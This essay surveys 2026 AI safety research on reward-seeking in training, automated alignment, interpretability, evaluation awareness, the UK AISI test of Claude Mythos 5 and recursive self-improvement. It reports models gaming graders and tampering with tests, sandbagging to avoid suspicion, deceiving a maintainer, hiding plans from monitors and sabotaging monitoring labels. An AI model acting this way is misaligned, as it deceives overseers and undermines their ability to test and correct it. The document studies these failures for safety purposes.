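The method also picked out models that others had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had produced a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that tampered with the tests meant to check its code. On one choice of coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the original. For a second cheating model, built on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

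The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. In December 2026 a blogger tried to reproduce the rise on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it (vigji 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces the effect. The implications for o3 are less clear, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their method reliable and warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

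A theory of which habits training strengthens would help to explain the difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a simple rule, borrowed in part from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of a model's attempts and scores on average Ā better than the rest, then each batch of training strengthens it by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training method. A cheat that appears in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains as much as a habit that appears in 20 percent with an advantage of 0.1. The report combines a behaviour's starting rate with its advantage in this way, and found that this predicted its later spread better than the starting rate alone.

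Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a more general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. The rule above suggests why. Suppose training covers 100 environments, and in each of them a different local trick appears in 10 percent of attempts. Each trick then makes up only 0.1 percent of all attempts. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could appear in just 0.1 percent of attempts in every environment, a hundred times less often than the local trick, and still grow as fast.

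If this is right, varied training, the standard fix for the coin problem, has the serious side effect of favoring the goal of pleasing the grader. It removes goals that work only in some environments, and pleasing the grader works in all of them.

A reward-seeker might be content with high scores and have no desire to rule the world, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how it could still contribute to disaster. It might put increasing effort into making things look good, whether or not they are. Its motives might also be unstable. If one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it could spread that goal to others through shared memory. Redwood's mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from o3 concerns only whom the model tries to please.

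### How hard the problem is

Some alignment failures now seem fairly easy to reduce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the job to AI agents. For each of ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, invented a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and posted the result for the others to see. The measure of success on each test was

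(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

so a model that went from 60 percent to 80 percent would have closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, because the overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on larger models too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it.

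In a test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations. Results improved on more than 80 percent of over 50 benchmarks, so reinforcement learning can spread good traits as well as bad ones.

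These studies are evidence that alignment methods achieve something, but they cover failures that people can already describe and measure. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimized for only one test produced methods that did not generalize, an example of Goodhart's law in alignment research. The team also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 more attentive to its grader.

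The agents also sometimes cheated, and monitors caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

Progress is harder to measure on problems that have no test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. The researchers collected 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference, and asked models to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, and most others were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With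 so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

The human figures may be more worrying. Baig and colleagues estimated the researchers' agreement on the proposals at only 53 percent before discussion. It reached 77 percent after discussion and the removal of close or doubtful cases. If experts differ this much over which research is promising, nobody has a reliable set of correct answers for the hardest parts of alignment, and a model that matched the experts perfectly would copy their mistakes.

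In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues describe how alignment research handed over to AI might look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then confidently release a misaligned system, even though no AI had tried to deceive them.

Difficult alignment alone is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for catastrophe. People could decline to build the systems if everyone knew alignment was impossibly hard, and a careless company could skip alignment even if it were easy. Difficulty matters because it makes people who are trying to build a safe system more likely to fail, and a company that tries hard may feel entitled to go ahead.

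### Kinds of opacity

People can be in the dark about an AI system in at least four ways.

The most familiar obstacle to alignment is that nobody can read an AI's *internals*. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and *interpretability* researchers try to work out what those numbers compute. They disagree about how hard this is. Many have thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which makes single neurons hard to understand. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who thinks this mostly does not happen. In Cammarata's audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds up, understanding a whole network may be much more feasible than people assumed, though Africa calls it a working hypothesis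 for now.

Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have a lot of work to do to understand the whole network, just as someone could learn the job of every employee in a company without finding out what the board is planning. Researchers usually look for *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a computation together. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers do not yet have a clear idea of what a circuit is or where one ends.

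Narrower tools work better. A *probe* is a simple detector for one particular thing in a network's activity. Højmark and colleagues report several of Anthropic's findings with tools of this kind. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader, even where the task did not mention one and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. When researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was affecting what it did. But a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, so these findings do not provide a list of a model's goals.

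A system's *goals* may be unknown for other reasons. People judge one another's aims well enough by watching and asking, without reading neurons. A language model's written reasoning also helps reveal its aims, but it is incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in some of those runs, the model acted on the grader without showing that aim in its written reasoning.

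Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Højmark and colleagues give examples, chosen for effect, of models that noticed a conflict between user and grader, concluded that it was a test, and chose the user because they thought the testers would want that answer. They also cite an early version of Claude Mythos that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Their own method tries to avoid the problem by instilling beliefs during training, so that the prompt contains fewer signs of a test.

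Finally, some opacity comes from developers keeping secrets. Højmark and colleagues could compare stages of o3's training because they were working with OpenAI. The Olmo experiment was possible because Olmo's developers publish versions from different stages of training for anyone to use. Outsiders have neither option for most leading models, so they depend on the company's own account. A law could remove much of this opacity, since it comes from companies' decisions and not from how neural networks work.

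### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. It attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. Anthropic, in its own published assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

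The case is fairly strong evidence of misalignment. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack when the institute replayed the scenario, which weakens the lenient explanation that the model thought everything in the exercise was fictional. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so teaching it more about right and wrong would probably not have been enough.

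Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The institute's finding could therefore mean that the newer models have become less inclined to do harm, or that they have become better at recognizing tests.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of runs in which a model attacks and s the share in which it suspects a test. Assume that it never attacks when suspicious, and that its suspicion has nothing to do with how it would otherwise have behaved. Its rate of attack when unsuspecting is then

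u = a / (1 − s).

In an invented example, an older model attacks in 40 percent of runs and is suspicious in 20 percent, so u is 40/80, or 50 percent. A newer model attacks in 10 percent and is suspicious in 80 percent, so u is 10/20, also 50 percent. The newer model attacks three quarters less often overall, but it is just as likely to attack when it thinks the situation is real.

The assumptions may be wrong in either direction. The newer model might have behaved well even without suspicion in the runs where it suspected a test, in which case 10 percent is the right figure and the improvement is real. Or the model may sometimes be suspicious without saying so, in which case even the runs that seem unsuspecting don't show how it would behave outside a test. Testers could learn more from more realistic scenarios, but the July test put a stranger's project at risk partly because it was realistic.

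The same doubt applies to more reassuring results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed instances (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In July 2026 Anthropic described four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. These results need not conflict, since the models and situations differed. But the case studies are evidence that models will misbehave in some circumstances, whereas a test that finds no sabotage is good evidence of safety only if the model would have behaved the same way unobserved.

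### Whether opacity is a cause

Opacity alone does not make a system an existential threat. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Such a program may mislead doctors and harm some patients, but it has no means of doing anything worse, however little anyone understands it, and the hospital can stop using it.

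A superintelligence could be an existential risk without being opaque. Suppose people could read all of its thoughts, but it had already secured enough machines and money to resist any attempt to switch it off. They could see that it planned to take over the power grid and still be unable to stop it. However, they could presumably have read its thoughts earlier, while it was still in the laboratory, so either they did not look or they looked and went ahead anyway. A takeover by a transparent system is much less likely if its developers check carefully and act on what they find.

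This suggests that opacity causes harm only by removing the chance to correct another problem. On Mackie's account of causation, it would still be part of the cause, as the missing sprinkler is in his example of a house fire.

In some cases, opacity adds to the danger as well as hiding it. It can give people the confidence to release a system they would otherwise have held back. It can make a seizure of power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive to a system that weighs its chances. It can also help to create misalignment during training. Developers often use monitors to catch and penalize cheating, but Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Suppose a model cheats undetected in 1 percent of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of this because the cheating earns a high score. After ten rounds, the odds have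 risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the model cheats in about 91 percent of attempts. If the monitor could have detected those cheats, training would have removed them.

Better monitors would help, but developers may not need to detect every cheat. When a monitor caught a model cheating, Hu and colleagues confined what the model learned from the cheat to a separate set of parameters, rather than punishing it, and deleted those parameters after training. This also removed cheats that the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned its intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

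## Recursive self-improvement and speed

Repairs of this kind take time to invent and more time to test on large models. Developers have less time if AI improves faster, and AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI.

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", because designing machines is one of those tasks. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument assumes each machine can design a better one. Even if each can, there might not be an explosion. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than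 the first.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for anything from AI helping human researchers to AI doing all the work. In that sense it has already begun, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a simple test. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI model to train the largest language model it could. It did so from that one request, and made some improvements when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. So AI can carry out many of the steps alone, but the test gives little reason to think it can build something better than itself.

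### Three kinds of speed

A warning that AI is "too fast" could refer to how quickly a system thinks and acts, how quickly capability grows from one system to the next, or how quickly people deploy new systems. One kind of speed can occur without the others. A model that nobody ever improved could still think a thousand times faster than its operators and finish an attack before they had read the first alert. A company could also connect a mediocre model to every hospital in a country within a month.

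Capability could also grow quickly while deployment stays slow. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Doing the former denies rivals the model's help and saves scarce computing power for the company's own research. Outsiders would then see modest progress while the most capable systems improved rapidly.

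Recursive self-improvement mainly concerns how fast AI's capabilities grow, though it could affect the other two speeds. For example, AI that makes AI systems run more efficiently will also make them think faster.

### The mathematics of an explosion

Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, doubling again and again in the same length of time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote at

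t* = 1 / ((r − 1) × k × A₀^(r − 1)),

where A₀ is the capability at the start. For example, if r is 2, k and A₀ are both 1 and we count time in years, then A = 1/(1 − t). Capability doubles in the first six months, reaches 10 after about eleven months, and reaches 100 less than four days before the end of the year. At the end of the year, the equation gives infinity.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The asymptote is a sign that the equation must fail before then, but capability might rise by many orders of magnitude first.

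To see why r might exceed 1, Ord starts from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential because the power of A, 1 − β, is less than 1.

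Now suppose AI does the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI turns computing power into research labour. With an amount C of computing power, the labour available is L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β),

so r = 1 + λ − β, and r exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, growth becomes about 15 percent faster with each doubling. If β is 0.8 instead, it becomes about 19 percent slower.

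This version assumes C stays constant, so it does not need new chip factories. It describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not directly in its intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could choose to work on intelligence too. The result might resemble a collective superintelligence, with a huge number of researchers who are individually no better than before.

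### Why the length of each cycle matters

Growth can be faster than exponential and still have no asymptote. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which makes capability grow as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the population grew. But in equations of this kind, growth like this occupies only a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

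Accounting for the time each cycle takes makes the band much wider. The equations above assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before it can use it. Ord calls the time for one cycle the *generation time*. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many fit into a year, and each can improve capability only by a finite amount. An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero.

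The time each generation takes also has to approach zero quickly enough. The table compares three laboratories whose first generation takes six months. In the first, each generation takes half as long as the one before. In the second, the time also halves, but never falls below one month. In the third, generation n takes 6/n months.

| Generation | Halving each time | Halving, with a one-month floor | 6/n months |
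|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finished at month 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| All | 12 | never | never |

Of the cases compared, only the laboratory that halves the time for each generation, starting from six months and with no minimum, fits infinitely many generations into twelve months. In the 6/n column, where generation n takes 6/n months, the time per generation also has no minimum, but the total still grows without limit.

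Ord proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Larger improvements do not produce an asymptote if the generation times shrink too slowly, but adding the same small amount each generation is enough if the times shrink fast enough.

Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how long each round of improvement takes. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. A model can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but those gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off as the technology approached some limit.

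This is only mildly reassuring, because the laboratory with a one-month floor still finishes 16 generations in two years. If each generation doubles capability, the last is 65,536 times as capable as the starting system. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's results also make an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Monthly growth that rises from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and continues in that pattern would never produce an asymptote, though it looks like the approach to one. Whether an asymptote lies ahead depends on the whole future course of the feedback, which nobody can measure in advance. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show how close those times were to a floor.

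### How fast AI is improving

According to Newsroom America, METR's plot of time horizons showed that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months. That rate means eightfold growth a year. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months, which means slightly more than threefold growth a year. Newsroom America also reports that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

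The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if there is a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people.

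The trend is harder to interpret as a measure of intelligence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs between failures. It could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

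AI also performs less well at work than projections from METR's measure suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared those projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Acceleration in those fields could still matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because much of AI research is programming.

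METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

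The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it. But METR had better access than any previous outside study of this question, and its conclusion is the best available estimate.

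Doubling the overall pace takes much more than a doubling of research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
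2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to ten. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Sceptics can also use the calculation, since it implies that ten times the labour only doubles progress.

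### Forecasts and the views of researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. We get about the same figure from 80 percent of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 percent.

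The group then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. The group's methods gave different dates.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
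| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think 2027 is likely, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods didn't all rely heavily on Anthropic's recent record. If Anthropic's acceleration proved temporary, several of the forecasts would be wrong.

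Automating research would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats automation and an explosion as separate questions and divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort even if computing power stays fixed, and the extra effort must make AI more capable. He now thinks AI supplies much more labour than he had expected, and he expects full automation sooner. But he has become only moderately more confident in an explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

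Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before any of this evidence existed. Twenty already named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected it to need fundamental breakthroughs.

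Participants explained this divide in several ways. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong, and a PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like cranks. Sceptics pointed out that companies need investors and so have reason to exaggerate. The sample is not enough to establish who is right, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and many participants came through personal recommendations. The evidence from 2026 favours the company researchers on how soon AI would do useful research, but it is much less informative about whether recursive self-improvement will lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.

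### What could slow it down

The interviewees most often named computing power as a possible limit, followed by data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to study, and many expected AI to find choosing harder. One suggested that a few ideas matter enormously while most are mediocre, and that models tend to learn what is typical. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests was useful to its staff, which is consistent with this concern.

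In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances and that progress in one part of a process does little if another part remains slow. In Ord's model, β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Slow steps limit an intelligence explosion more than the basic model allows. If experiments take up a tenth of the time needed to build an AI model and cannot be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking can make the whole process only ten times faster.

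Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic already rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the milder claim that bottlenecks will begin to matter later. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Thorstad's objections therefore remain a good reason to doubt an explosion without limit, but a weaker reason to doubt several years of progress at a few times the old pace.

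Anthropic's post *When AI Builds Itself*, which Conitzer quotes, describes bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. It cannot bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. The post concludes that most people would feel change at the pace these bottlenecks allow.

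Slow processes may delay new medicines and factories, but that is little reassurance about our ability to control AI. Legislatures, courts and regulators are also slow, and society relies on them to respond. If laboratories speed up and elections do not, voters will have fewer chances to intervene for each advance in AI.

### What speed adds to the danger

Ord argues that faster AI research would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI can test thousands of changes to a training method against an automatic score, but a company deciding whether to release the result, or a country debating a new law, would not speed up nearly as much. AI can also accelerate some safety research, as the experiments on well-defined alignment failures showed, but it has been less successful at judging which safety research is worth doing.

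Faster progress leaves developers less time to correct faults. As a rough illustration, suppose capability doubles every year and people take six months to find and repair a serious fault. Capability grows by a factor of 1.4 in that time, so the repair will probably still suit the current system. If progress is ten times as fast, capability grows by a factor of 32 in those six months, and developers may have repaired a system that is already obsolete.

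The same figures apply to the jump between two versions released six months apart. At the ordinary pace, the weaker version gives people some warning of what the stronger one will do. With a 32-fold jump, society might never see a system capable enough to cause an alarming accident but too weak to cause an irreversible one. Developers could release systems more often to keep the steps small, but they would then have to test each one in about a tenth of the time.

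Faster progress also widens a lead. A company three months ahead of its rival has a system about 1.2 times as capable at the ordinary pace, and 5.7 times as capable if both companies move ten times as fast. That could let one company, or one AI system, dominate the rest. Six interviewees told Field and colleagues they feared that the first organisation to automate its research would pull away from everyone else. A wider lead could also have some benefit for safety, because a cautious leader could use some of it for testing without falling behind.

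Perhaps the most distinctive danger is that a flaw could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. It might select training examples that teach them its own goals. A flaw could also spread by accident, if an AI that had learned to please graders wrote the tests for the next model and rewarded the same habit.

Even a small chance of error would add up over many generations. Suppose each generation has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping the goals that people intended, and nobody ever corrects a failure. The chance that all 16 generations in the earlier example keep them is

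0.95^16 ≈ 44 percent.

At 99 percent per generation, it is about 85 percent. The figures would be better if later systems could find and repair their predecessors' mistakes, and worse if an early failure made later ones more likely.

A misaligned AI might hesitate to build a more capable successor. If it wants to preserve its goals and does not know how to align a successor, building one could be as risky for it as building AI is for people. This could slow self-improvement, but it is not a dependable safeguard, because it would not restrain an AI that cared only about its current task, or one that knew how to copy its goals reliably and hide them from people.

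### Whether AI can align its successors

Conitzer doubts that people have thought clearly about where self-improvement would lead. In October 2026 he joined a working group, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

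- At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it mostly stays in the digital world.
- At the second, it acts directly in the physical world, perhaps running factories that build robots and more factories. People can still understand its reasoning.
- At the third, it understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp.

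To illustrate the third level, Conitzer imagines asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner but not about the move. Similarly, an AI might sincerely want to know what people think of its plans but be unable to get a useful answer.

The levels call for different precautions. Better computer security would help at the first level, and control over factories would help at the second. At the third, people could formally approve every decision and still lose power over their future, even if the AI never deceived anyone. Conitzer does not know how anyone could argue that the second level is likely and the third is not. This is a fair complaint, but it also means that nobody has shown the third level to be likely.

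Many researchers hope to keep up by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but calls full automation "a contradiction in terms". When people hand over all the remaining work, the system that receives it is already either aligned or not. Building that system would be the last alignment research people did, so they would still have to solve the problem themselves. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI consults faithful simulations of people, but that is not feasible today. A less faithful simulation would depend on a learned model of what people want, and that model might be wrong.

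The best reply is that people could make the handover gradually, by aligning a modest system, using it to help check a slightly stronger one, and repeating the process. The first system would only have to be trustworthy enough to help with the next step, rather than able to solve alignment for a superintelligence.

This reply weakens the charge of contradiction, but it works only if there is time to check each step. A laboratory that trains a new generation every month may not have that time, and human checks may become a formality. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an AI has labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple systems on familiar questions, overruling a superhuman AI that vouched for its successor would be harder still.

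### Separating self-improvement from catastrophe

A system can improve itself and remain harmless. In Ord's example, a model keeps rewriting the software around it, but its progress would probably level off soon because the model itself stays the same. Other forms of self-improvement could stop because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the training data contains too little about some part of the world. If progress stopped well below the capability a takeover requires, its speed would hardly matter.

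A high ceiling would not be sufficient on its own either. If a self-improving system had the goal of keeping people in charge and passed that goal on intact, each generation would be better at protecting human control and might refuse to build a successor it could not vouch for. The system could still leave people behind if it reached Conitzer's third level, so its designers would have to limit its pace or what it decides for others.

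Catastrophe is also possible without self-improvement. Human researchers could build the same dangerous system themselves, only later. In Ord's equation, capability eventually passes any finite level even when r is below 1, as long as nothing stops the growth. If the system that crossed the threshold in 2060 were misaligned, opaque and well connected, its slow development would not make it easier to switch off. The extra decades would help only if people used them to solve these problems.

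Slow growth in AI capability might even make gradual disempowerment more likely, because people could get used to losing influence little by little, whereas a sudden leap might frighten governments into acting.

Self-improvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is mainly a way for AI to acquire other dangerous properties, above all superhuman capability, and it leaves less time to correct mistakes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) fits this view. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. Self-improvement comes closest to being a threat in itself when AI systems pass hidden flaws on to their successors, but this still requires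 an initial flaw.

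## Control of resources and access to the physical world

A system that improved itself far beyond human ability might still run only on one company's computers. To kill people or take power from them, it would have to move money, run machines, give orders or get people to do these things for it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how easily intelligence would give a system this kind of power.

### How intelligence becomes power

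Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence (I), which he treats as skill at picking out ideas worth testing, from knowledge (K) and control (C). Control is the set of actions a system can actually carry out. He scores each from 0 to 1 and sketches an agent's effect on the world as

competence = IKC + KC + C.

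C alone covers cases like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits a police state and does enormous harm without understanding much. KC covers following a known recipe. Intelligence appears only in IKC, where it needs the other two. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked algebraic notation, good observations of the planets and the experiments that prompted Einstein's theory.

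Suppose K and intelligence (I) are both 0.5 and control (C) is 0.2, which makes competence 0.35. Doubling intelligence raises competence to 0.40, while doubling control raises it to 0.70. Control has the larger effect because Luuk's formula includes it in every term, so the example isn't evidence that control matters more in reality. The formula also holds control fixed when intelligence increases, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect it to use its intelligence to gain more control.

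Operators give an AI some of its resources, such as computers, tools, accounts and permissions, usually because an assistant with more access is more useful. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial limits are poor evidence of its later ones. They also distinguish authority from technical access. For example, a company might forbid its AI to make payments but leave the bank account password where the AI can read it.

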